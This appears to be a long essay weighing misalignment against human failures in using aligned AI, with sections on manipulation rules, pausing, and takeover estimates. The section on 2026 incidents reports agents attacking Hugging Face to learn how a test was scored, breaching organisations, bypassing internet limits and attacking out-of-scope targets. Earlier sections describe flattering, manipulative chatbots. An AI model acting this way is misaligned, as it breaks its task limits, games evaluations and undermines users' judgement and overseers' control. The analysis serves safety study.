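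People's own approval is a poor test of an adviser. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants gave higher ratings to the flattering answers that made them less willing to apologise. Experts may do better, but in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, Dickens (2025) doubts that they can judge philosophy at the level needed. They can tell that Kant was a better philosopher than an undergraduate, but perhaps not whether he was better than Hume, and Dickens thinks the problems ahead require better work than either produced.

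An adviser's track record is a stronger test when there is one. Suppose one AI is right about 70% of important strategic questions and another about 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each would have to answer about 350 questions whose answers later became known. That is feasible for questions about next month's oil price, but a government that makes two decisions a year, each with results that take fifty years to appear, will never have enough data.

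One participant in a forum discussion argued that people should hand philosophical thinking over to AI, because Claude already reasons better and has better starting values than the people who will make the decisions. Dai replied that AIs could give very different answers to different people, and wondered what answers Elon Musk gets about philosophy from Grok, his company's chatbot. Two hostile leaders whose AI advisers reflected their own opinions would disagree as much as before and be more certain they were right.

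A reader of Dai's post on strategy said that advisers could prevent a dangerous race only if people trusted them, they deserved that trust by using reliable methods and avoiding self-deception, and different advisers had enough in common to trust one another's reasoning. The advisers would then warn against rapid self-improvement only if it was dangerous, and everyone could act on the warning together. The reader expected strategic ability to improve along with AI in general, but thought that shared trust would require auditing and new institutions.

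Shared trust matters because good advice to one side may not be enough. In the race example, an honest adviser could end the race if the developers had underestimated the danger badly enough. Otherwise it would have to tell each selfish developer that racing is in its interest, or propose a deal with inspections and penalties. For the deal to work, each side would have to believe that the other's AI wasn't helping it cheat.

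Dai thinks key decision-makers wouldn't necessarily think to ask an AI the right questions or trust its answers by default, and he hopes a strategically competent AI could help with this too. But an AI that works out how to get a president to accept its advice is learning to persuade presidents. Even if the advice is good, the president would find it hard to tell this persuasion from manipulation.

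### Rules against manipulation

*Article 5* of the European Union's AI Act in some cases bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones. According to *Prohibited practices*, published by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the technique must have the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by making them appreciably less able to reach an informed decision. It must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. An amending law keeps this ban and adds two others to Article 5 from December 2026.

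The simplest cases involve messages that people can't consciously perceive. The European Audiovisual Observatory describes an example from the European Commission's guidelines, in which images or text flash up during a video too quickly for viewers to notice. The Commission's original proposal covered only subliminal techniques, and the European Parliament pressed for a wider ban. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate anyone. It could therefore cover a chatbot that learned manipulative tactics from users' ratings without its developer's knowledge.

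The requirement of significant harm excludes much of what worries Dai. The Act's introductory text, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, mentions harm to people's physical or psychological health and financial interests. If the mining company were in Europe and its AI lied to the residents, who stood to lose $20,000 each, the ban might well apply. If the AI used only true statements and argued openly that loving a valley is childish, a court would have to decide whether the AI had impaired or informed their judgement. A person whose values change while their health and savings stay the same may have no case. The Act also exempts AI used only for defence or national security, and some governments might stretch that exemption.

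AI companies have set their own rules. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) defines a threshold, which the company calls exploratory, for a model that could "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations and so cause additional harm on a severe scale. Before the company releases such a model to the public, an internal body must review a written safety case and decide that the remaining risk is acceptable.

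The company recommends fairly modest protection against theft of such a model, partly because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. This reasoning makes sense for a propaganda campaign that journalists can expose, but it is less convincing for value corruption, since people are more likely to overlook a slow change in what they care about than a sudden one.

The threshold also comes under misuse, so it mainly concerns people who would exploit a model, rather than chatbots that distort their users' judgement by accident. Google DeepMind may consider whether other companies' public models have the same ability with weaker safeguards, because its own release would then add little risk. If every company reasoned this way, the least careful one would set the standard. The framework also treats background checks and access restrictions as sufficient against insiders for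 now. These controls might stop a dishonest engineer, but probably not the head of the company, the insider that *AI-enabled coups* warns about.

Tests could partly make up for the narrow threshold. In March, Google DeepMind (2026) described experiments that measure people's attitudes before and after they talk to an AI. Some participants talk to an AI explicitly instructed to steer them, some to one with less explicit instructions, and others use no AI. The researchers measure both how readily the AI tries to manipulate people and how well it succeeds, so they might notice a model that manipulates people without much prompting.

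The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked persuasion as a severe risk, with a "critical" level for AI that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. The second version, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three kinds of capability, and persuasion isn't among them. OpenAI now deals with persuasion through the Model Spec (its guidelines for how models should behave), limits on political campaigning, and investigations of misuse.

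OpenAI said it removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework because persuasion didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, was unconvinced. He agreed that many aspects of persuasion need a response from society, but didn't think this excused the company. When he asked OpenAI's model o3, it recommended restoring persuasion at least as a topic of research. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider issue for society and regulators.

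New laws have since partly brought the subject back. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with European and Californian rules, lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. It describes three levels of capability for each of the other risks, including cyberattacks, but none for manipulation, because OpenAI considers its approach exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. Monitoring can detect a network of fake accounts spreading propaganda, but it is much less likely to detect that a head of government has gradually come to agree with a chatbot.

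In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework again (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*), but on 1 September *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 version. OpenAI's announcement was mainly about hacking and closer monitoring of its own models. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%, which is substantial for a company in a race.

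OpenAI also reorganised its Model Spec on 29 October around five values, including honesty and human agency. Under the new text, models should help users make their own decisions. This addresses the problem of helpful AI distorting judgement more directly than a misuse threshold does. However, CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that current models don't yet fully reflect the update. OpenAI also already had written guidelines against sycophancy when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o.

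### Dickens's case against relying on research

All these remedies take time to develop. Dickens argues that if AI transforms the world within the next decade, ordinary research won't solve what he calls post-alignment problems, the existential problems AI may bring even if people solve alignment. He lists eight, including misuse, malevolent actors, gradual disempowerment, moral error and the welfare of AI systems, though the last isn't mainly a human safety problem.

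Dickens notes that some comparable philosophical problems have seen little progress in 300 years, and that most research deals with only one of the eight problems, even though failing at any of them could be catastrophic. If researchers had an independent 80% chance of solving each problem, they would have only about a 17% chance of solving all eight. The real chances are surely related, since a breakthrough in ethics would help with several problems at once. This supports one of his four alternatives, looking for research that would help with all the problems. He thinks this approach has rapidly diminishing returns, because at some point people have to choose a strategy and pursue it.

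A second alternative is to pause the development of the most advanced AI until people know how to solve these problems. Dickens thinks the case for this is in one way stronger than the case for pausing because of misalignment. Companies are at least trying to solve alignment, but he says they are ignoring the other problems, apart from a weak effort at Anthropic. The case is weaker in another way, because most people don't care about some of these problems and might waste the extra time, and an aligned superintelligence might do better than they would.

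People could also build AI of roughly human ability first, use it to work on the problems, and wait for answers before building anything more capable. Dickens's main worry is that AI will probably be better at AI research than at philosophy, so by default it will set off an explosion of progress before it has solved the philosophical problems. The plan therefore depends on stopping at the right moment, and he thinks its supporters should already be preparing for a pause.

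Alternatively, researchers could try to make a future superintelligence more likely to solve these problems itself. Dickens knows of nobody working on this full-time, and companies might not adopt a method that requires very different training. Finding the right answer also doesn't guarantee that anybody acts on it. Dickens claims that nearly all moral philosophers agree that factory farming is wrong, yet it continues. A superintelligence that does what people want might discover that they are making a terrible mistake and still help them continue.

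Dickens concludes that a pause is the best option, though he doubts it is achievable or certain to help. One reader who also wanted a global pause did not know how to help bring one about but knew of steps that might reduce inequality and the concentration of power. Direct research can make sense for such a person even if Dickens is right about the overall odds.

Another reader, calebp, didn't understand why AI wouldn't solve these problems. The reader argued that if humans can solve them, human-level AI should be able to as well, and that a superintelligence would almost by definition be better at philosophy than people are now. The reader agreed that AI might be worse at philosophy than at tasks that are easier to check, but wasn't very worried that people would align a superintelligence and then get no good philosophy from it.

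This is a good answer to the claim that AI won't be able to do the work, but a weaker answer to Dickens's points about timing and what people will do with the results. For example, a superintelligence could produce an excellent argument against the virtual world a year after everyone had moved into it. Calebp accepted part of this, agreeing that people would have to make sure AI was used on these problems.

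### Pausing now or later

Calebp also thought that a pause at human-level AI would reduce the risk of misalignment, because people would have much better evidence that they could control AI at that level than they would for a superintelligence. In a separate discussion, someone else guessed that a pause might be ten times as useful if AI could already help solve the problems. According to Dai, the philosopher Will MacAskill also prefers a later pause.

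Dai would rather pause now, and asked why there could be only one pause. He argued that an early pause would set a precedent, create the means of enforcing a later one, and give researchers time to make AI better at philosophy and strategy. Otherwise, he fears, a later pause would begin with AI that speeds up technology and manipulation much more than wisdom. MacAskill's position surprised him because MacAskill expects the future, if humanity survives, to achieve only 5% to 10% of its potential value. If so, a lot depends on choices people make early in the transition, and each month without a pause leaves fewer of those choices open.

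The disagreement depends partly on whether an early pause makes a later one more likely. Suppose a one-year pause now would produce one year's worth of progress on human safety problems, and a later one-year pause, with AI's help, would produce ten. If the later pause has a 30% chance of happening without an early one, waiting for it gives an expected three years of progress. If pausing now raises that chance to 50%, it gives an expected total of six years. If pausing now exhausts the public's patience and lowers the chance to 10%, the expected total is two. Dai accepts that the best timing is unclear if people have the will for only one short pause.

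The tenfold speed-up is also uncertain. If Dai is right that AI could slow philosophy down, waiting for its help would gain nothing. Researchers could look for evidence now by checking whether people who use AI to study a hard question reach better answers or only become more confident.

A pause at either time has to include rival developers, because a careful developer that stopped alone might have nothing to protect people from a careless developer's AI, including its attempts to manipulate them. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the need for defences against other AI the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, but added that this argument must not become an excuse for recklessness (quoted in Willison, 2026).

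Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, summarises a paper in which faster news of a rival's actions can make it either easier or harder for companies to stop. If one company stops first and hopes that its rival will follow, faster news helps, because the rival can respond sooner. But it also reduces what each company loses by waiting until it has seen the other stop. At intermediate levels of trust, more transparency can therefore undo an arrangement in which both would have stopped early. Inspectors would help more if the companies had also agreed on a date for stopping, with a penalty for missing it.

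Dai's preferred plan combines an AI pause with research into making people more intelligent. When asked what he would do with a billion dollars' worth of AI labour if no pause came, he said he would want strategic advice, and might start by asking a sufficiently competent AI what questions to ask it. He would still have to decide how far to trust the AI's answers.

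## Whether human safety problems deserve more attention than misalignment

Anyone with a billion dollars' worth of AI labour would have to decide how much to spend on aligning AI and how much on helping people use aligned AI well. In a simple model of this choice, *a* is the chance that the most powerful AI is aligned, and *h* is the chance that people then use it well. If misaligned AI always ruins the future, the chance of a good outcome is *a* × *h*.

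Suppose one person is hopeful about alignment but not about people, and puts *a* at 0.8 and *h* at 0.3. Another expects alignment to fail but has more faith in people, and puts *a* at 0.2 and *h* at 0.7. The table shows what each would gain from an improvement of ten percentage points.

| | Chance of a good outcome | Gain from ten points on *a* | Gain from ten points on *h* |
|---|---|---|---|
| ***a* = 0.8, *h* = 0.3** | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
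| ***a* = 0.2, *h* = 0.7** | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.02 |

The numbers are only illustrative, but in this model adding ten points to the lower factor always helps more than adding them to the higher one. Two people can therefore agree about every human weakness and still have opposite priorities if one thinks alignment will probably succeed and the other doesn't.

Raising one factor by ten points may also take much more work than raising the other by the same amount. Suppose 1,000 people work on alignment and 50 on human safety problems, and progress depends on the percentage by which each workforce grows. One more person adds 0.1% to the first group or 2% to the second. If human safety problems are ten times less tractable, that person would still improve *h* twice as much as *a*. With the first set of numbers in the table, they would do about five times as much good by working on human safety problems.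 With the second set, they would do nearly twice as much good by working on alignment. So neglect can make human safety problems the better choice even if they are harder, but not if alignment is unlikely enough to succeed.

### The case for alignment first

The model treats the two factors alike, but they differ in timing. Nobody can correct a misaligned superintelligence, or fix anything else, once it has taken control. If people are still foolish when an aligned one arrives, they may have time to become wiser, and they can ask it for help.

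Shah thought it would probably be easy to get a well-motivated AI to realise that it should help people understand their values and avoid irreversible actions with large effects until it has done that. He also expected that an AI trying to help would make mostly small mistakes, which are much less likely than bad motives to cause extinction. He was less optimistic about protecting people from manipulation by other AIs, a task that requires great competence and can't be postponed, but he thought that problem was further away.

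Dai agreed that the AI would easily realise it should help, but thought that helping would be much harder. He also doubted that an AI could identify irreversible actions without already knowing what people value. For example, someone who cares only about preventing suffering might conclude that they should spend everything they have on stopping humanity from settling space. For that person, a month spent on anything else is an irreversible loss. An AI that is slightly unsure of its user's values can avoid any action that would be irreversible under a plausible version of them, but if it has very little idea of them, almost every option may count as irreversible, including doing nothing.

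Christiano suggested a more concrete way to postpone the problem. An aligned AI could look after a person's wealth and security in a competitive world while the person lived somewhere sheltered, or even in cold storage. The person would develop at their own pace and take control of their resources once they were mature enough. Their values wouldn't have to change to keep them competitive, because the AI would compete for them. This plan requires solving alignment first. Christiano thought it showed that people who care about how their values change already have a reasonable idea of how to protect them.

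He thought the main obstacle to preventing bad changes in values was that most people don't care, and that anyone trying to change that would be competing with many other forces in society. This is an argument about tractability, and it is compatible with *h* being very low.

In 2018 Christiano roughly estimated that AI had more than a one-in-three chance of becoming far better than people within the equivalent of 20 years. If it did, he thought misalignment would destroy about 20% of the future's value, which gives an expected loss of about 7%. He guessed that trying to influence how society's values change would be about a tenth as cost-effective as working on alignment.

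Dai thought the two risks were about the same size, and that each was above 20% if AI became that capable. He asked how Christiano could believe that most people don't care about corruption of their values and yet expect it to reduce the future's value by only about 2%. Perhaps Christiano thought the loss was much larger but nearly impossible to prevent, or that people who don't care how their values change lose nothing when those values change. The first explanation would make human safety problems serious but working on them a poor use of effort, while the second would make them less serious than Dai believes.

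Christiano also sketched what a good argument for Dai's position would need. Human values would have to be very sensitive to their environment, so that the changes within one generation might halve the value of the future. AI would have to speed up those changes far more than it sped up our understanding of how to prevent them; he gave this perhaps a 50% chance. Better understanding would have to make a real difference, and researchers would have to be able to reach it in time. If each of these four steps had an even chance, research could prevent an expected loss of about 3% of the future's value. Dai could reply that there are other routes to the same disaster, such as deliberate manipulation, and that their chances add up.

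Which problem someone should work on also depends on their skills. Christiano was one of the main people developing what he considered the most plausible approach to alignment, and he had built up intuitions about it that he couldn't easily pass on. That was a good reason for him to keep working on alignment, but it is a much weaker reason for a philosopher, a psychologist or an expert on coups to retrain as a machine-learning engineer.

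### The incidents of 2026

Alignment is less urgent if *a* is already close to 1, but the incidents of 2026 are evidence that it isn't. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were taking a test of their hacking ability. METR, which evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, though OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack, whose main purpose seems to have been to find out how the test was scored.

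Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three real organisations during tests going back to April, as Anadolu Agency (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Anthropic had set up the tests wrongly, so human mistakes contributed. In September, an OpenAI agent got round the limits on its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

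The UK's AI Security Institute tested the same tendency. The Next Web (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, reports that an early version of GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its scope without being asked in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks were simulated, and the institute had switched off OpenAI's safeguards against hacking. Even so, the more capable model overstepped its limits more often, so we can't assume that models will become more obedient as they improve.

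None of these agents tried to seize lasting control of anything, and the companies stopped them. The incidents show that developers can't yet reliably keep capable agents within the limits of a task. But we can't infer from them how likely a superintelligence is to be misaligned, so they are compatible with putting *a* at either 0.2 or 0.8.

The companies also noticed these failures and reacted; OpenAI paused training and shelved a model. A chatbot that slowly changed what its users care about would be less likely to lead a company to pause training, because no victim would complain.

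### Problems that leaders can see

AI companies have a selfish reason to fix any misalignment they can see. One forum reader pointed out that the heads of the leading companies would gladly accept a way to stop AI escaping human control, because they would lose everything too. The reader also thought some of them would like superintelligence to make them emperor of the universe, and would be less keen on a solution that prevented this.

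Shah has said he is optimistic about AI safety mainly because he expects people to see problems in advance, while Dai worries about the problems they won't see. In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and governments understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow an AI's release until somebody solves it. Judging by what holds up a release, he thinks the most legible problem for xAI, Elon Musk's company, is probably wokeness. His examples for most other companies are a model that says it wants to exterminate humanity or that helps terrorists make biological weapons. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may release the AI while the problem is unsolved.

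Dai concludes that work on very legible problems may do no good, or even harm. If leaders are waiting for a solution, finding one leads them to release powerful AI sooner, which leaves less time for the problems they can't see. Helping them understand an illegible problem doesn't hasten the release. Dai thinks it is almost as good as solving the problem, because it gives them a reason to wait.

Suppose *a* is 0.8 and *h* is 0.3, and new alignment research raises *a* by 0.1. If the research also leads to earlier release, which lowers *h* by 0.04, the chance of a good outcome falls from 0.24 to 0.9 × 0.26, or 0.234. The research does harm if it lowers *h* by more than about 0.033. But if *a* is 0.2 and *h* is 0.7, the same changes raise the chance from 0.14 to about 0.2. Dai's argument is therefore strongest for people who already expect alignment to go well.

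He also thinks it is risky to oppose superintelligence only because it might be misaligned. If somebody announced a breakthrough in alignment, the public would see no reason to keep waiting, even though people might be no wiser than before.

One reader of the post worried that solutions to visible problems would make hidden ones worse, and found this more concerning than earlier release. The reader's main example was training AI on human approval. The flattering chatbot fits this concern, since the training that led it to flatter users also helped make chatbots useful enough to sell.

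### Whether leaders would wait

The argument assumes that leaders hold back when they see a serious problem. One critic doubted this because the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself MechaHitler. Another expected competition to push companies into releasing an AI even if someone had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophe. If so, solving visible problems would not bring release forward, because leaders would not have waited for the solution, but showing them the hidden problems would also achieve little.

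Dai replied that his argument still applies to whichever problems do delay release. He is right, but his advice is then harder to follow, because researchers have to guess which problems those are. Events in 2026 suggest that some problems do delay release. OpenAI cancelled a release over agents that exceeded their scope, although Anthropic weakened its promise to pause.

Dai thinks the idea came from his brain trying to work out why he felt bad on hearing that Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, was joining Anthropic, although he had often said that he wanted more philosophers to work on AI safety. A critic replied that Carlsmith's work would raise both *a* and *h*. Carlsmith was going to work on the written guidelines for Anthropic's models, and the critic thought it extremely unlikely that the company would delay a model because its guidelines were mediocre. Without him, the critic argued, dangerous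 AI would arrive on the same date with worse guidelines, which would increase the risk of an AI takeover and make the future worse even if no takeover happened.

Another reader was suspicious of any argument that people should avoid doing something good because others will respond badly. Dai answered that people who make AI more capable could say the same, since they too want AI that is eventually both safe and powerful, and the harm from their work depends on somebody releasing AI too early.

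### Whether hidden problems matter

Some critics thought Dai might be directing scarce talent to the wrong problems, since visible problems may be visible because they are important. One reader feared that the post would draw researchers away from urgent work towards "fruitless navel-gazing", and asked for examples of alignment problems that had once seemed obscure but since become obviously important.

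After Dai published his list of problems, a reader proposed testing each one by trying to tell a plausible story in which leaving it unsolved leads to catastrophe, even if the AI is corrigible and aligned in the ordinary sense. The longer people try and fail, the more likely it is that there is no such story. The reader suggested that researchers record how much time they spend trying, so that others know when to give up.

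This test is useful, and several human safety problems pass it. The race between two cautious governments with obedient AIs is easy to explain, and so is the ruler whom nobody can remove. Some of the more abstract problems on Dai's list do worse, and a civilisation might be able to leave them until later. But the test favours sudden disasters over gradual ones, because a slow change in what people care about doesn't make a good story.

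Dai himself describes a different objection, based on Christiano's views, that visible problems may have to come first because solving them teaches researchers how to solve the hidden ones. For example, training today's models on human feedback might build the skills needed to align models too capable for people to judge directly. Dai would ask how promising that route is, and whether some less visible problems would still be safer and more valuable to work on.

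The critic who defended Carlsmith's move similarly argued that safety research may be most productive just before AI becomes dangerous, when researchers can experiment on models that show the problem. By then the problem will probably be obvious to everyone, so researchers who avoid it because it is obvious would leave the field just as progress became possible.

Research can also make a problem visible. If every defence against misuse of a chatbot fails when researchers attack it, the results are an argument for caution. An experiment on whether AI advice makes people less willing to apologise can likewise make a human safety problem visible. Dai accepted one reader's suggestion that the most important hidden problem may be that leaders don't realise they shouldn't base their decisions only on the problems they can see. It might be possible to persuade them of this without explaining every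 item on his list.

### How much of the future survival secures

In more detailed estimates published in 2023, Christiano put the chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. AI takeover made up 22 points. Another 9 came from most people dying for other reasons, such as a more destructive war. The last 15 covered other failures during a period of rapid change, such as people driving themselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia or making unwise commitments. He warned that the numbers had about "0.5 significant figures" and that he might give quite different ones on another day.

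If we count everything except takeover as human failure, these estimates put *a* at 0.78 and *h* at about 0.69. Raising *a* by ten percentage points would add about 0.07 to the chance of a good outcome, and raising *h* by ten would add about 0.08. So even by a leading alignment researcher's estimates, equal improvements to the two factors are about equally valuable, before we consider tractability and neglect. One reader observed that people going crazy seemed about as big a risk as takeover and far more neglected, and wondered whether anyone could do much about it.

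Christiano put the chance of takeover by the AI that people build at about 50% if nobody tried to prevent it, and 15% with the efforts he expected. If he is right, work on alignment and control greatly reduces this risk in total, but his estimates don't show how much one more researcher would reduce it. There seems to be no comparable estimate for human safety problems.

Others divide the risk differently. One reader gave a similar chance of takeover but thought the world was very robust, and that people would have to actively try to ruin it in other ways. An essayist on the Effective Altruism Forum estimated a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, and about an 8% chance that AI leads to extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. The essayist's estimates would make *a* very high and alignment a lower priority.

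These estimates treat the future as either good or ruined, whereas MacAskill asks how good it would be. In *What We Owe the Future*, he thought a surviving humanity could expect to achieve less than 1% of the value it might have achieved. He later moved closer to 10%, then settled on 5% to 10%, the range Dai cites in arguing for an early pause. We can add this to the model as *h*, the share of the best possible value that people achieve with aligned AI. If *a* is 0.8 and *h* is 0.075, the expected result is 6% of what was possible. Making alignment certain would raise it to only 7.5%, while doubling *h* would raise it to 12%.

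This is probably the best argument for giving human safety problems more attention, but it depends on an unusual standard, under which a long, free and happy future counts as almost a total loss if the best possible future is vastly better. Someone who thinks a free and happy future is already most of what matters will give *h* a much higher value. MacAskill's estimate also changed about tenfold because of arguments alone, so it isn't a stable basis for dividing a budget. Even if he is right that the future could be much better, nobody has shown that researchers know how to make it so.

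### Whether people would rule better than AI

In the model, a future run by misaligned AI has no value. Christiano thinks that such a future would be bad in expectation but might not be terrible, and that many people could survive it. If misaligned AI would achieve a value of *m*, the expected value is *ah* + (1 − *a*)*m*, and raising *a* by ten percentage points adds only a tenth of the difference between *h* and *m*. With *h* at 0.3 and *m* at 0.1, that increase is worth a third less than it would be if *m* were zero. If *m* were higher than *h*, aligning AI with people would make the future worse.

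Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, compares one human safety problem, a person or small group using AI to seize the world, with AI seizing it for itself. He argues that people fall far short of their own moral standards, and that current AI models are much nicer, more patient and more honest than people. He therefore expects future AI to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would. But he notes that this may not hold, because future systems will get much more training in doing profitable work and proportionally less in being helpful, honest and harmless. He calls the piece a rough research note and claims only that human takeover could plausibly be worse.

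Comparing a typical AI with a random person isn't quite right, because an AI that seizes the world isn't typical. A reader of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* accepted that AI may have better values than people on average, but argued that we are much less certain what those values will be. Suppose we score values so that people average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and AIs average 1 with a standard deviation of 3. If takeovers come only from the worst tenth of each group, the average human usurper scores about −1.8 and the average AI usurper about −4.3, even though AIs score higher overall.

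The people who seize power aren't typical either. Dominant people are more likely to cheat and to hold power, and a would-be dictator may be worse than the worst tenth of the population. In the example, the average human usurper would have to be more than four standard deviations below the human average to be as bad as the AI, but those standard deviations are guesses. A participant in the LessWrong discussion recalled that writers there had considered the question before and concluded that human takeover is probably better in expectation than AI takeover. The question had also been a common topic at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. None of this is evidence about how a superintelligence would behave.

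Even if Davidson is right, that doesn't mean people should stop trying to align AI. He compares two kinds of takeover, and most futures with aligned AI may involve neither. If *h* is low mainly because one person might seize power, the obvious response is to make that harder, which raises *h* without giving up control of AI.

### How researchers divide their time

There doesn't seem to be an adequate count of the money or researchers devoted to each kind of problem. In their 2018 exchange, Dai estimated that about 20 people worked full-time mainly on getting AI to have the right motives, though he put a question mark after the number. He knew of nobody working full-time on the corruption of human values. The field has grown enormously since then.

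A proper count would also be hard. A researcher who stops a chatbot flattering its users is working on both alignment and a human safety problem. Someone who tests whether a model can manipulate people might have either a misaligned AI or a human propagandist in mind. Budgets would be hard to divide for the same reason, and a company's spending on preventing misuse also includes a lot of ordinary security that has little to do with how people's values fail.

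Dai and Christiano disagreed about the risks but nearly agreed on how many people should work on each. Dai suggested as a rule of thumb that a risk ten times bigger than another should have about ten times as many people working on it. By this rule, even someone who thought value corruption was ten times less important than alignment should have wanted at least two people working on it for every 20 working on alignment. Christiano said he would be happy with roughly that ratio. He added that one problem can deserve ten times as many people as another even if an additional person would do more good on the smaller problem. As far as Dai knew, nobody was working on value corruption in 2018.
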